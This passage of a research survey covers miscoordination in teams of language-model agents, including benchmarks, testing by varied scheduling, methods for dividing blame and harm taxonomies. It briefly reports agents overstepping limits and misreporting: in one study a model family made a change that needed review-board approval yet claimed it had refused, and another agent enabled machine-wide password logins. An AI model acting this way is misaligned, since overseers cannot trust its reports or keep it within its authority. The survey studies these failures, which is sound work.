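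Messages seem to have helped a lot. The plan didn't help silent teams. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' inability to check on one another or repair the plan when something went wrong. But most of the control figures match whole numbers of tasks out of 35, the size of a subset the researchers used for other tests. If the controls ran on that subset, the plan made a difference of only about two tasks.

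The teams' advantage over the single agent is also hard to interpret because the teams took more actions. Each agent acts once per round, and runs lasted 28.0 rounds on average for the single agent and 26.4 for the teams, so even a team of three took nearly three times as many actions. The advantage might have been smaller if the number of actions had been equal.

### Choosing a fair standard

Comparing a team with the best joint plan requires knowing that plan. In a small scenario, a program can calculate it, as Paliskara and colleagues did for the token budget. In GovSim's fishery, simple arithmetic gives the largest sustainable catch. In coding tasks, researchers can write a joint solution themselves. For each pair of requests that needed changes to the same code, Mediratta and colleagues checked that separate solutions passed their own tests, that merging them failed, and that a joint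 solution passed everything. These checks ensure that a good outcome exists and that the agents can't reach it by luck when their separate solutions are merged.

When nobody knows the best plan, a tester can check whether the outcome matches what the agents would have produced by working one after another. Database engineers call such an outcome serializable. In the conference example, £500 would remain in the budget whichever agent went first, so the balance of £800 fails the test. Lyu and colleagues wrote conditions of this kind by hand for their ten pairs of clashing tasks, and only 13 per cent of runs without coordination met them.

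The number of possible orders grows quickly, from two with two agents to 24 with four, although many orders may lead to the same result. The test also misses some failures, such as overfishing, where agents would empty the lake even if they acted one at a time.

Another objection is that it is unfair to compare the agents with a single agent that has all the information. Mediratta and colleagues accept this for large software projects, where gathering thousands of developers' requests in one place would create a bottleneck. They use the single agent to find out whether the model can do the work, and treat its result as a ceiling. A fairer comparison is with agents that take turns, because each still receives only its own request. These agents satisfied both requests in about half of the cases. Taking turns is realistic for two agents but not for 100, where each might have to wait for 99 others.

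### Waste and damage behind a finished task

A success rate ignores what success cost. If the four agents had spent 40 units on the 20 tickets and finished them all, they would have had a perfect success rate after wasting half their work. Kim and colleagues measure the extra cost as coordination overhead:

(team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100%

Overhead averaged 58 per cent for agents that worked separately, 263 per cent for teams of peers, 285 per cent for teams with a leader and 515 per cent for the hybrid. It isn't always waste, since the teams with a leader did far better than a single agent at financial analysis, but a team should have to justify it with a better result.

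*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) measured waste more directly, in simulated teams that learned by trial and error and didn't use language models. Agents chose tasks spread over a map. If several chose the same task, the closest agent kept it and the others lost a turn. If five agents choose tasks A, A, A, B and C, Cardei and colleagues count one conflict, because more than one agent chose A, and two lost turns. If they choose A, A, B, B and C, there are two conflicts but still two lost turns, so the number of conflicts alone is a poor measure of the time wasted.

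Teams with almost the same overall reward could differ a lot on these measures. Penalising conflicts during training changed how the agents coordinated but had little effect on the reward. The researchers also warn that few conflicts may only mean that the agents are doing very little, so they also report task throughput, the number of finished tasks divided by the length of the run.

Finished tasks can also leave damage behind. For each of 507 cases, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a business database with the state it should be in. The agent can take any route to that state, but a duplicate support ticket or a change to the wrong order counts against it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter check that replays every change an agent made and compares it with a list of changes the user authorised. This can reveal a harmful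 step that the final state doesn't show.

Both benchmarks were designed for an agent carrying out a user's request, and only the first kind of check, comparing states, transfers easily to miscoordination. In the price program, the users had authorised both the cache and the bulk update, so checking against a list of permitted changes would not reveal a problem. Comparing states would reveal the old price, but only if someone had written down what the price should be.

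Comparing states is also safer than relying on what agents report. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents business tasks that included a change requiring prior approval from a review board. One family of models made the change but said it had refused. A judge reading the transcript would have marked those runs as safe, but the database showed the change.

### Tests that pass by luck

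Miscoordination can depend on which agent acts first. The room booking survives if agent B happens to read the budget after agent A saves it, so a single successful test is weak evidence that the agents can safely share the file. If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the probability that it never appears in *k* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Khurdi found that one run is often too few even when only one agent is involved. In the first part of the study, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes caused damage, but on average a single run showed no damage 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. In a team, results can also vary with the order in which the agents act.

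Repeating a test may not be enough to expose the fault, because one agent may nearly always be faster than the other. The tester can deliberately vary the order of the agents' steps. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to do this for ordinary programs with several parts running at once. It defines the depth of a fault as the smallest number of ordering conditions enough to cause it. The lost update has depth two because agent A must read the budget before agent B saves it, and agent B must read it before agent A saves it.

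Their scheduler gives each part of the program a random priority and always runs the highest-priority part that isn't blocked. To look for faults of depth *d*, it also picks *d* − 1 random steps at which it lowers the priority of whichever part is running. With *n* parts and at most *k* steps in total, each run finds a given fault of depth *d* with a probability of at least

1 / (*n* × *k*ᵈ⁻¹)

In the budget example, two agents each read once and save once, so *n* = 2, *k* = 4 and *d* = 2, and the probability is at least one in eight. If the agents take 100 steps between them, the guaranteed minimum falls to one in 200. The actual chance is often much higher, because several orders can cause the same fault.

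The guarantee only partly applies to language models because it assumes a fixed program with fixed inputs, and an agent may choose different steps each time it runs. A tester can still hold back agents' tool calls and release them in different orders, so that rare orders occur more often.

Several experiments have varied timing in simpler ways. *Async-RBench* (2026) controlled when a main agent received results from its helpers. All nine agents tested completed fewer tasks when results arrived during their work than when results arrived in a batch. The helpers ran afresh each time, so some of the difference may be chance. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) repeated an experiment under a barrier schedule, in which all agents finish a step before any starts the next. The agents' use of the shared memory hardly changed, so irregular timing alone does not explain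 that use.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) measured how much a delay in one model call slows the whole job. Adding one second to a single call lengthened a simple two-agent job by about 1.05 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a longer process in which agents design, write and test software, the average slowdown was 48.1 seconds. The median was only 13.9 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the average. Some of the slowdown may also come from language models taking different paths on different runs.

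The failure rate depends on the task as well as the timing. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, counted how often agents acted on information that had changed since they read it. The rates were 1, 35 and 100 per cent for three kinds of work, the first and last of which Khan designed to produce extreme results. A team can therefore look reliable on a benchmark where agents rarely access the same state and fail constantly on one where they often do.

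Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test. Once developers know which order of steps causes a fault, they can write a test that forces that order every time.

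## How can blame be divided when no agent disobeyed?

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an agent caused a harm if the harm would not have happened had that agent acted differently. The test works on the lake when four agents take 10 tonnes each and a fifth takes 12. The total is 52 tonnes, two more than the lake can sustain in a month. If the fifth agent had also taken 10, the total would have been 50, so the fifth agent caused the overfishing.

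The test fails when all five agents take 12 tonnes. If any one of them had taken 10, the total would still have been 58. Even if that agent had kept to 10 every month, the lake would still have been empty in the third month. So by this test, none of the five is to blame for a collapse that they caused together.

In other cases, every agent is to blame under the test. The price program would have shown the right price if agent A hadn't added the cache, or if agent B's bulk update had cleared it. Both changes are therefore but-for causes of the wrong price, and the test gives no way to divide the blame between the agents.

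The result also depends on what we imagine the agent doing instead. If one of the five agents had taken nothing, the total would have been 48 tonnes, which is under the limit, so by that comparison each of them caused the overfishing. Before running the test, someone therefore has to settle what an agent should have done. For the lake, the obvious choice is to take 10 tonnes, an equal share of the limit.

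Legal scholars have proposed looser tests for such cases. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses Richard Wright's test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. If four agents take at least 10 tonnes each, a fifth agent breaks the limit by taking 12 tonnes but not by taking 10, so all five agents are causes. This fits the common view of the case, but the test doesn't determine each agent's share of the harm.

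### Two ways to calculate a share

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing gains, averages each agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined in. Suppose all five agents start at 10 tonnes and switch to 12 one at a time. If the harm is the number of tonnes over the limit, every switch adds two tonnes whatever the order, so each agent is responsible for 2 of the 10 excess tonnes. If the harm is only that the agents broke the limit, the first one to switch causes all of it. Each agent comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its share is again one fifth.

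Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), count how far an agent was from being decisive. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this agent's act, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

At the lake, the fifth agent's choice between 10 and 12 tonnes would decide whether the group broke the limit only if the other four agents each took 10. So *k* is 4 and the degree of responsibility is again one fifth.

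The two methods agree here only because of the particular numbers used. If the lake could bear 55 tonnes, the agents would break the limit only when at least three of them took 12. Two agents would have to change before a third became decisive, so each agent's degree of responsibility would be one third, while its Shapley share would still be one fifth. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of one sixth because five others would have to switch to make the result 6–5. The eleven degrees add up to more than one, so they can't serve as shares of a bill. But *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) notes that they roughly match how people allocate responsibility.

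Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, but they depend on how one measures it. Suppose agent 1 takes 18 tonnes, agent 2 takes 12 and the other three take 10 each, for a total of 60. If the harm is measured in excess tonnes, agent 1's share is 80 per cent and agent 2's is 20. If the harm is only that the limit was broken, agents 1 and 2 are each responsible for half, because either excess alone would have broken it.

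An exact calculation also needs the outcome for every combination of agents. Five agents have 32 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so researchers usually estimate the shares from a sample. Each outcome also needs a reliable score. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model scored the answers of different combinations of agents three times. For 22 per cent of the scoring criteria, the three verdicts on at least one combination differed, even though the answers had not changed. In one case, all three agents had failed to oppose a proposal clearly, and the method put too much of the blame on the one with the most visibly hesitant wording.

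### Difference rewards

Researchers who train teams of agents have a related problem, because a score for the whole team doesn't show an agent whether its own choice helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's solution, described in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), was to reward each agent with the difference it made:

team's score − team's score with this agent's act replaced by a default

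If the default is to do nothing, this is the change that would have followed if the agent "had never existed", as Wolpert and Tumer put it in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*. The default can also be any other act, or an average over the agent's available acts.

In the lake example, the team loses one point for every tonne over the limit. If each of the five agents takes 12 tonnes, the score is −10. The table shows how one agent's difference reward varies with the default.

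| Default for this agent | Team's score with the default | Agent's difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take nothing | 0 | −10 |
| Take 10 tonnes | −8 | −2 |
| Average of taking 10 and taking 12 | −9 | −1 |
| Take 12 tonnes | −10 | 0 |
| Take 14 tonnes | −12 | +2 |

Depending on the default catch used for comparison, the same catch makes the agent responsible for the whole loss, a fifth of it or none of it. If the default is a larger catch, the agent even earns credit. If the default is to catch nothing, the five agents' rewards add up to −50, five times the actual loss.

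None of this matters for training. If the agent switches from 12 tonnes to 10, the team's score and the agent's difference reward both rise by 2, because the part the researchers subtract doesn't depend on what the agent did. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this alignment holds for every default. The subtraction is useful because it removes much of the noise that other agents cause. If the lake is over its limit whether the agent takes 12 tonnes or the default of 10, the agent's difference reward for taking 12 is −2 no matter what the other four take, whereas the team's score changes with every catch.

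A similar method now exists for language models. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a system called C3 keeps the conversation fixed up to a certain point, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares the results.

Difference rewards and Shapley values can assign very different credit for duplicated work. When two agents build the same feature, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero if the default is to do nothing, even though the feature exists. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley values for training teams of language models, predicts that duplicated work will earn almost nothing. But with two agents, each comes first in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

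### Finding the decisive error automatically

In practice, developers usually want to know where a run went wrong. In automatic failure attribution, a language model or other program reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with Who&When, a set of 184 hand-labelled failures from 127 systems. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. The annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels.

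The labels are based on a version of the but-for test. An agent's action is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is left unchanged and everything after it is run again. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

Current models do much better on the same data. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them on both parts of Who&When, the runs of automatically generated teams (9 steps on average) and the runs of hand-crafted teams (29 steps).

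| Correct answers | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-crafted teams | Step, hand-crafted teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 63 and 28, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by only one case in the last column. Even the best models miss the step in about half of the short runs and three-fifths of the long ones.

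Blame is hard to assign partly because the records are incomplete. Who&When's logs contain what agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer couldn't reliably explain at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When from the logs alone. They collected 220 failures with complete records. An agent that could search these records, and also knew the correct answer to the task, identified the agent at fault in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step at fault in 30.3 per cent. Its accuracy on steps fell to about 17 per cent without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. With the complete records, letting it rerun parts of the job raised its accuracy on steps only slightly, to 33.3 per cent.

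*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 12,326 failures. Its makers replayed the start of a successful run, inserted one error and let the run continue. This gives each failure a known cause, but inserted errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. For *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program that looked at one step at a time and so couldn't compare an agent's claim with what had happened earlier. It found 95 to 100 per cent of the errors in runs from two of the systems. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8 per cent of the errors in runs from one of those two systems.

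In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1's score fell by about four points. A specially trained model may therefore score highly only because it has learned how the dataset was made.

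Simple guesses can also score well. In the logs of a small model handling customer requests, always blaming the last step was right 88 per cent of the time for airline requests and 96 per cent for retail requests, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). On Aegis, a dataset that asks for every faulty agent in a conversation, Xu and Gao found that blaming all the agents scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0. On a stricter measure that requires naming exactly the right agents, blaming all of them scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7.

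### When no single error was decisive

This research mostly assumes that agents act one at a time and that one of them made the decisive error, and neither assumption suits miscoordination. When five agents fish at once, no catch comes first. When all five take 12 tonnes, correcting only one agent's catch doesn't save the lake, so the run has no decisive error by the usual definition. In the price program, correcting either agent's change would have been enough, so under the rule of choosing the earliest error, the blame falls on whichever agent happened to act first.

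Even when agents take turns, choosing a single culprit involves a judgement about their duties. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. The agent that invented the fact is at fault under the rule of the earliest decisive error. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could have recovered until the checker missed the mistake. The same log could therefore have different labels in two datasets without either label being an error.

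Experts disagree about real logs as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experienced AI engineers marked every step that they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. Many disagreements arose because the engineers had different ideas of the right plan. For example, an engineer who thought the team should have searched the web first would mark a step that seemed sound to one who was happy for the team to start by writing code.

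One alternative is to look for every smallest set of changes that would have made the run succeed. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, tried this with a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined the solvers' results. They corrupted messages from one or both solvers in 24 arithmetic problems, then restored the correct messages in different combinations and reran the last step. In eight of the problems, both messages had to be restored. Testing one message at a time found the right repair in none of these eight, while also testing pairs found it in all 24 problems.

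At the lake, the only such set contains all five agents. In the price program there are two sets, one with agent A's change and one with agent B's. These sets are more useful to a developer than Shapley shares, which would be one half each both in the price program and in a case where two agents had made separate mistakes that both needed fixing. But Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they already had a correct version of every message. They also tested no more than two changes together, which would not be enough for the lake.

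Rerunning a job has another weakness with language models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that when a developer changes one step, every later step can also turn out differently by chance. Nearly half of the failed group orders with Opus 5 succeeded when rerun without changes, so a developer has to test each change several times and compare the results with unchanged reruns.

### The problem of many hands

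In 1980 Dennis Thompson named the human version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands". A group is clearly responsible for an outcome, but it is hard to hold any individual member responsible. Thompson was writing about public officials, whose decisions pass through many people. With AI agents, the group includes the agents, the people who gave them their tasks, and the companies that built the models and the software around them.

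One way to divide the blame is by how much each agent contributed to it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows that the Shapley value is the only method of doing this that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total blame, and renaming the agents must not change them. Finally, if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, its share in the first situation must be at least as large as in the second.

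The philosopher David Cooper's comparison with a stew challenges the first condition. A stew's flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, and nobody can say what fraction of it belongs to the carrots. Likewise, the wrong price came from the combination of the cache and the bulk update, and neither contained half of it. If so, assigning an agent half the blame is a convention for dividing a bill and doesn't describe anything the agent did wrong.

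Each agent's contribution is still a good basis for dividing blame in training, where the only aim is to improve the agents' joint results. Developers should first exclude failures that no agent could have avoided. *Verifying the Verifiers* warns that treating a defective task as an agent's error adds noise to training and corrupts what the agent learns.

### Did each agent take reasonable care?

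A second answer is to judge each agent by what it could have known and done. Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility for this reason. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth, because each believed there was a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot. They add that in law, what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know.

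For an AI agent, reasonable care could mean checking the current state before changing it, reading its messages, announcing its plans and asking when it is unsure. Applied to earlier cases, this standard separates agents that the but-for test lumps together:

| Case | What care required | Did an agent fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Group order | Reading messages before ordering | Yes, in many runs |
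| Trial copy with the faulty software | Reporting the copy after noticing it | Yes, agent A |
| Conference budget | Rereading the balance before saving | Yes, agent B |
| Price program | Asking about a cache that agent B had no reason to suspect | No |
| Nine agents and two servers | Finding out the others' choices, which was impossible | No |

Some attribution methods already work roughly like this. *BLADE* (2026) examines what information an agent received, how the agent used it and whether its decisions met the task's requirements. The instructions for *VerifyMAS* (2026) allow several culprits but excuse an agent that only followed a faulty agent's orders, unless its own action also contributed. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), where one agent searches by questioning others, the searcher is at fault if it never contacted an agent that held a correct document. Otherwise, the agents it questioned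 are at fault.

The main objection to judging each agent separately is that every agent may turn out to have almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen whose lake will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish and concludes that holding back would achieve nothing. Because these beliefs are reasonable, each fisherman's blame is close to zero, even though together they kill the lake.

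Friedenberg and Halpern respond by asking how easily the group could have coordinated. A group's blame is the amount by which it could have reduced the chance of harm, multiplied by

(*N* − extra cost of coordinating) / *N*

where *N* sets how far cost counts as an excuse. Suppose our five agents are certain to overfish, but agreeing on a quota would reduce the chance to 10 per cent. If the agreement costs 5 and *N* is 100, the group's blame is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The Shapley value divides this equally, giving each agent about 0.17. If the agents had no way to communicate, and no other way to coordinate, the group's blame would be zero.

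The reasonable-care standard suits debugging best, because a failed check points to something a developer can change, like the unread messages in the group order. It doesn't matter whether that fault was the original cause, so *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis that leads to a change that works, whether or not it identifies the earliest mistake.

### Holding the designer responsible

A third answer blames whoever designed the deployment, such as the person or company that let several agents edit one budget without a version check, or fish one lake without a quota. If the agents couldn't communicate, somebody decided to run them that way. These safeguards are often easy to add, and agents usually can't install them. Design faults are also common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs found that poor coordination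 and poor system design do as much damage as the mistakes of individual models.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) offers a way to separate such faults from the agents' own. The categories include faults in an agent, its authority, its environment and the rules it was given, and a reviewer can name a main cause and several contributing ones. If a travel agent tries to spend more than its budget allows, the fault lies with the agent or its authority. If nobody told it about a rule on accessible travel, the fault lies in the description of the world it was given.

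The strongest objection is that there may be no single designer. One company may build the model, another the software that runs the agents, and a third may connect them to its customers' calendars. When each user brings an agent, as in the clinic or the group order, perhaps no one planned the combination. The problem of many hands then recurs among the people involved. A designer may also have been unable to foresee a particular clash, and if designers were liable for every clash, the companies that build the models would have less reason to make agents more careful.

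Even so, this approach suits liability best, because people and companies, unlike agents, can pay compensation and change the system. The reasonable-care standard can still be applied to the people, by asking whether the designer tested the agents together, limited what they could take and gave them a way to communicate.

Joint and several liability also lets a victim collect compensation before anyone has settled how to divide the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that the victim can recover the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, which must then try to recover part of the money from the others. For example, a customer who lost £9,000 could claim it all from the company that ran the agents, and that company could seek a contribution from the software's maker.

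The Shapley value could help to divide the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who applied it to cases where the damage each party did depended on what earlier parties had done. The results seemed reasonable and fitted some past court decisions. However, the courts in those cases had a sequence of acts to follow, and there may be no such sequence when agents act at the same moment.

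## When is miscoordination a harm, and how severe is it?

If two agents write the same report, their owner pays twice for one result. An urgent patient could be seriously harmed if a clinic's agents leave them without an appointment, as some agents did in the simulated clinic. People disagree about whether miscoordination belongs in a measure of safety or only of capability.

On one view, miscoordination is poor performance, and capability scores already cover it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this view, although it studies single agents. Jones and colleagues looked for harm that agents cause on a computer while carrying out harmless requests. One agent, asked to set up an account with limited access, turned on password logins for the whole machine, making it easier to attack. They count such behaviour as unsafe only if the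 agent worked deliberately towards the harmful result. They leave out mistakes such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because more capable models will probably make fewer of them. A safety score that rises whenever models improve would add little to a capability score, and it could let a developer present ordinary progress as progress on safety. By this standard, the price program isn't a safety failure, because neither agent was working towards a wrong price.

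On the other view, miscoordination should count in safety scores once it destroys data, blocks people outside the team or can't be undone. The patient loses the same hours whether the agents were malicious, careless or unaware of one another.

The dispute is mostly about whether the cause or the consequence should decide if miscoordination counts as a harm. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect has a capability problem, but the crash still belongs in the accident statistics. Likewise, one missed appointment can count against both a team's task success and its safety. Better models may fix the fault later, but that doesn't help patients at a clinic that uses today's models.

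### Accidents in which no component failed

Older kinds of engineering support the second view. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. Just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

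Every part had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. The plant needed a rule about how the parts worked together, requiring cooling water to flow whenever the catalyst did. The price program lacked a similar rule requiring every price update to clear the cache.

Leveson separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification, and an engineer can judge it by examining the part. Safety depends on how the part interacts with the rest of the system, so nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing how the plant around it works.

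Some of Leveson's other cases closely resemble miscoordination among agents. At an iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because each of two departments was waiting for the other to repair it. A military satellite was lost in a rocket launch after everyone assumed that someone else had tested the software with the actual flight data. In 1994, American fighter aircraft shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer believed she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

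Accidents caused by miscoordination may be common where responsibilities meet. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry by Jacques Leplat, who found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where people worked on the same thing, although such joint work was a small share of all activity. That figure comes from human workers in one industry, so we can't infer a rate for AI agents from it.

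These cases show that sound parts can combine to cause a loss, but not which losses are bad enough to call harm. According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), Leveson's accident model, STAMP, defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A company could then count wasted tokens as a safety failure, or decide that it can accept a few missed appointments. Whether missed appointments count as harm depends heavily on whether the patients have a say. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that safety is a matter of degree. They argue that engineers can estimate a risk, but that deciding how much of it to accept is partly a moral and political question.

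The comparison is also weaker for language models because it is harder to tell whether an agent met its specification. The reactor's computer had an exact rule, but a prompt leaves most of the expected behaviour unstated. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP's methods need changes for systems that learn from examples instead of following a written procedure.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to think of the missing rule before the accident. Dulac and colleagues reply that designers can limit the damage without foreseeing every cause. Ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink. For a team of agents, the nearest equivalent is probably a backup that no agent can delete.

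### Where existing lists put it

The best-known list of failures in teams of language models is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). The researchers developed it by closely reading records of 150 runs, then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. Agreement between annotators on the labels was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. The failures include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.

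MAST classes all of these as failures, not harms. Its labels describe how a run went wrong but not the damage that resulted, so an ignored message could have the same label whether it delayed a slide show or erased a customer's records.

Later lists have the same gap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 specific labels. Because it starts from failed runs, it can't include harm from runs that finished their task, such as the one in which the trial copy kept its faulty software while both agents reported success. A sample of 50 runs contained every broad category, but some labels, including poor information sharing, were extremely rare. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information. It adds failures that MAST lacks, such as never discovering what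 another agent can do.

MAST does give a reason not to leave miscoordination to capability scores. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the MAST researchers' conclusion that better base models won't be enough to remove all 14 kinds of failure, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail badly if its structure is flawed. If they are right, the reason for excluding general mistakes applies poorly to miscoordination. But they made this forecast in 2025 about models that have since been surpassed.

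Two Australian publications treat miscoordination as a risk to the whole system. One of them, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), is written for organisations that control all their own agents. It argues that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together. Of its six failure modes, the closest to miscoordination is an agent's wrong assumption about other agents' knowledge, goals or future actions. In another, agents built on similar models fail in the same way at the same time.

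Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also takes account of how likely the failure is and how bad its effects would be. A lost update in a lunch order and one in a medical record are therefore the same failure mode but very different risks. Reid and colleagues don't grade severity because they think it depends too much on where an organisation uses its agents.

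The August 2026 framework from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, written by largely the same team, treats the governance of interacting agents as both an AI safety concern and a business one. It sorts deployments by who is in charge: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Who is in charge affects severity because it determines who can repair the damage. For example, a company can restore its own overwritten file from a backup, but it can't order a stranger's agent to return a booking.

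Safety benchmarks mention miscoordination but hardly test it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and named coordination failures as one kind of multi-agent risk. Nine of the 40 focus on multi-agent risk. Judging by the review's descriptions, these nine cover collusion, fraud, leaks of private information and agents that an attacker has corrupted, and none is designed to test miscoordination. The review's search ended in March 2026, so newer benchmarks may have begun to test it.

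This result is partly due to the review's exclusion of benchmarks that measure only task performance, which would rule out CooperBench. So researchers do test miscoordination, but they mostly report it as a capability problem. Li and colleagues also found that only two of the 40 benchmarks weight harm by its severity. The rest could score an unnecessary notification the same as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account.

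### Incidents outside the laboratory

The clearest records of real losses concern money. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026, using public reports about 21 agent frameworks. Many involved a single agent, such as one that kept retrying a failed request, but Khan links 11 catalogued incidents to several agents drawing on one budget at the same time.

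The mechanism resembles a lost update. Suppose $10 remains in the budget and an agent starts three helpers, each with an $8 job. All three see $10 and go ahead, so together they spend $24. Each check was correct when the helper made it. In Khan's tests, ordinary code for running helpers side by side overspent in all 30 trials, and a version with a proper lock never did.

The catalogue doesn't show how often this happens, because Khan looked specifically for overspending and could see only public reports. The count of 11 is also rough, because two people who independently sorted the cases by mechanism agreed only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

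There is much less evidence of other kinds of harm. A few faults are on record, such as the runaway loop in OpenClaw, but the best-documented lost updates, deadlocks and missed appointments come from experiments. Li and colleagues add that benchmark results have not been validated against data on real incidents. The lack of records doesn't mean that the harm is rare, since a shop that finds an old price on its website may correct it without learning that two agents caused the error.

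### The parts of a severity grade

Several existing scales contain useful parts, although none was made for miscoordination. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an agent does after an attacker has misled it. A reversible action that affects only the current user gets level 2, an irreversible one gets level 3, and anything that reaches another party or shared state gets at least level 4. Reversibility and scope matter for miscoordination too. But agents that share files change shared state constantly, so a trivial overwrite and a disastrous one could both get level 4. The scale also has no grade for damage that agents cause without being attacked.

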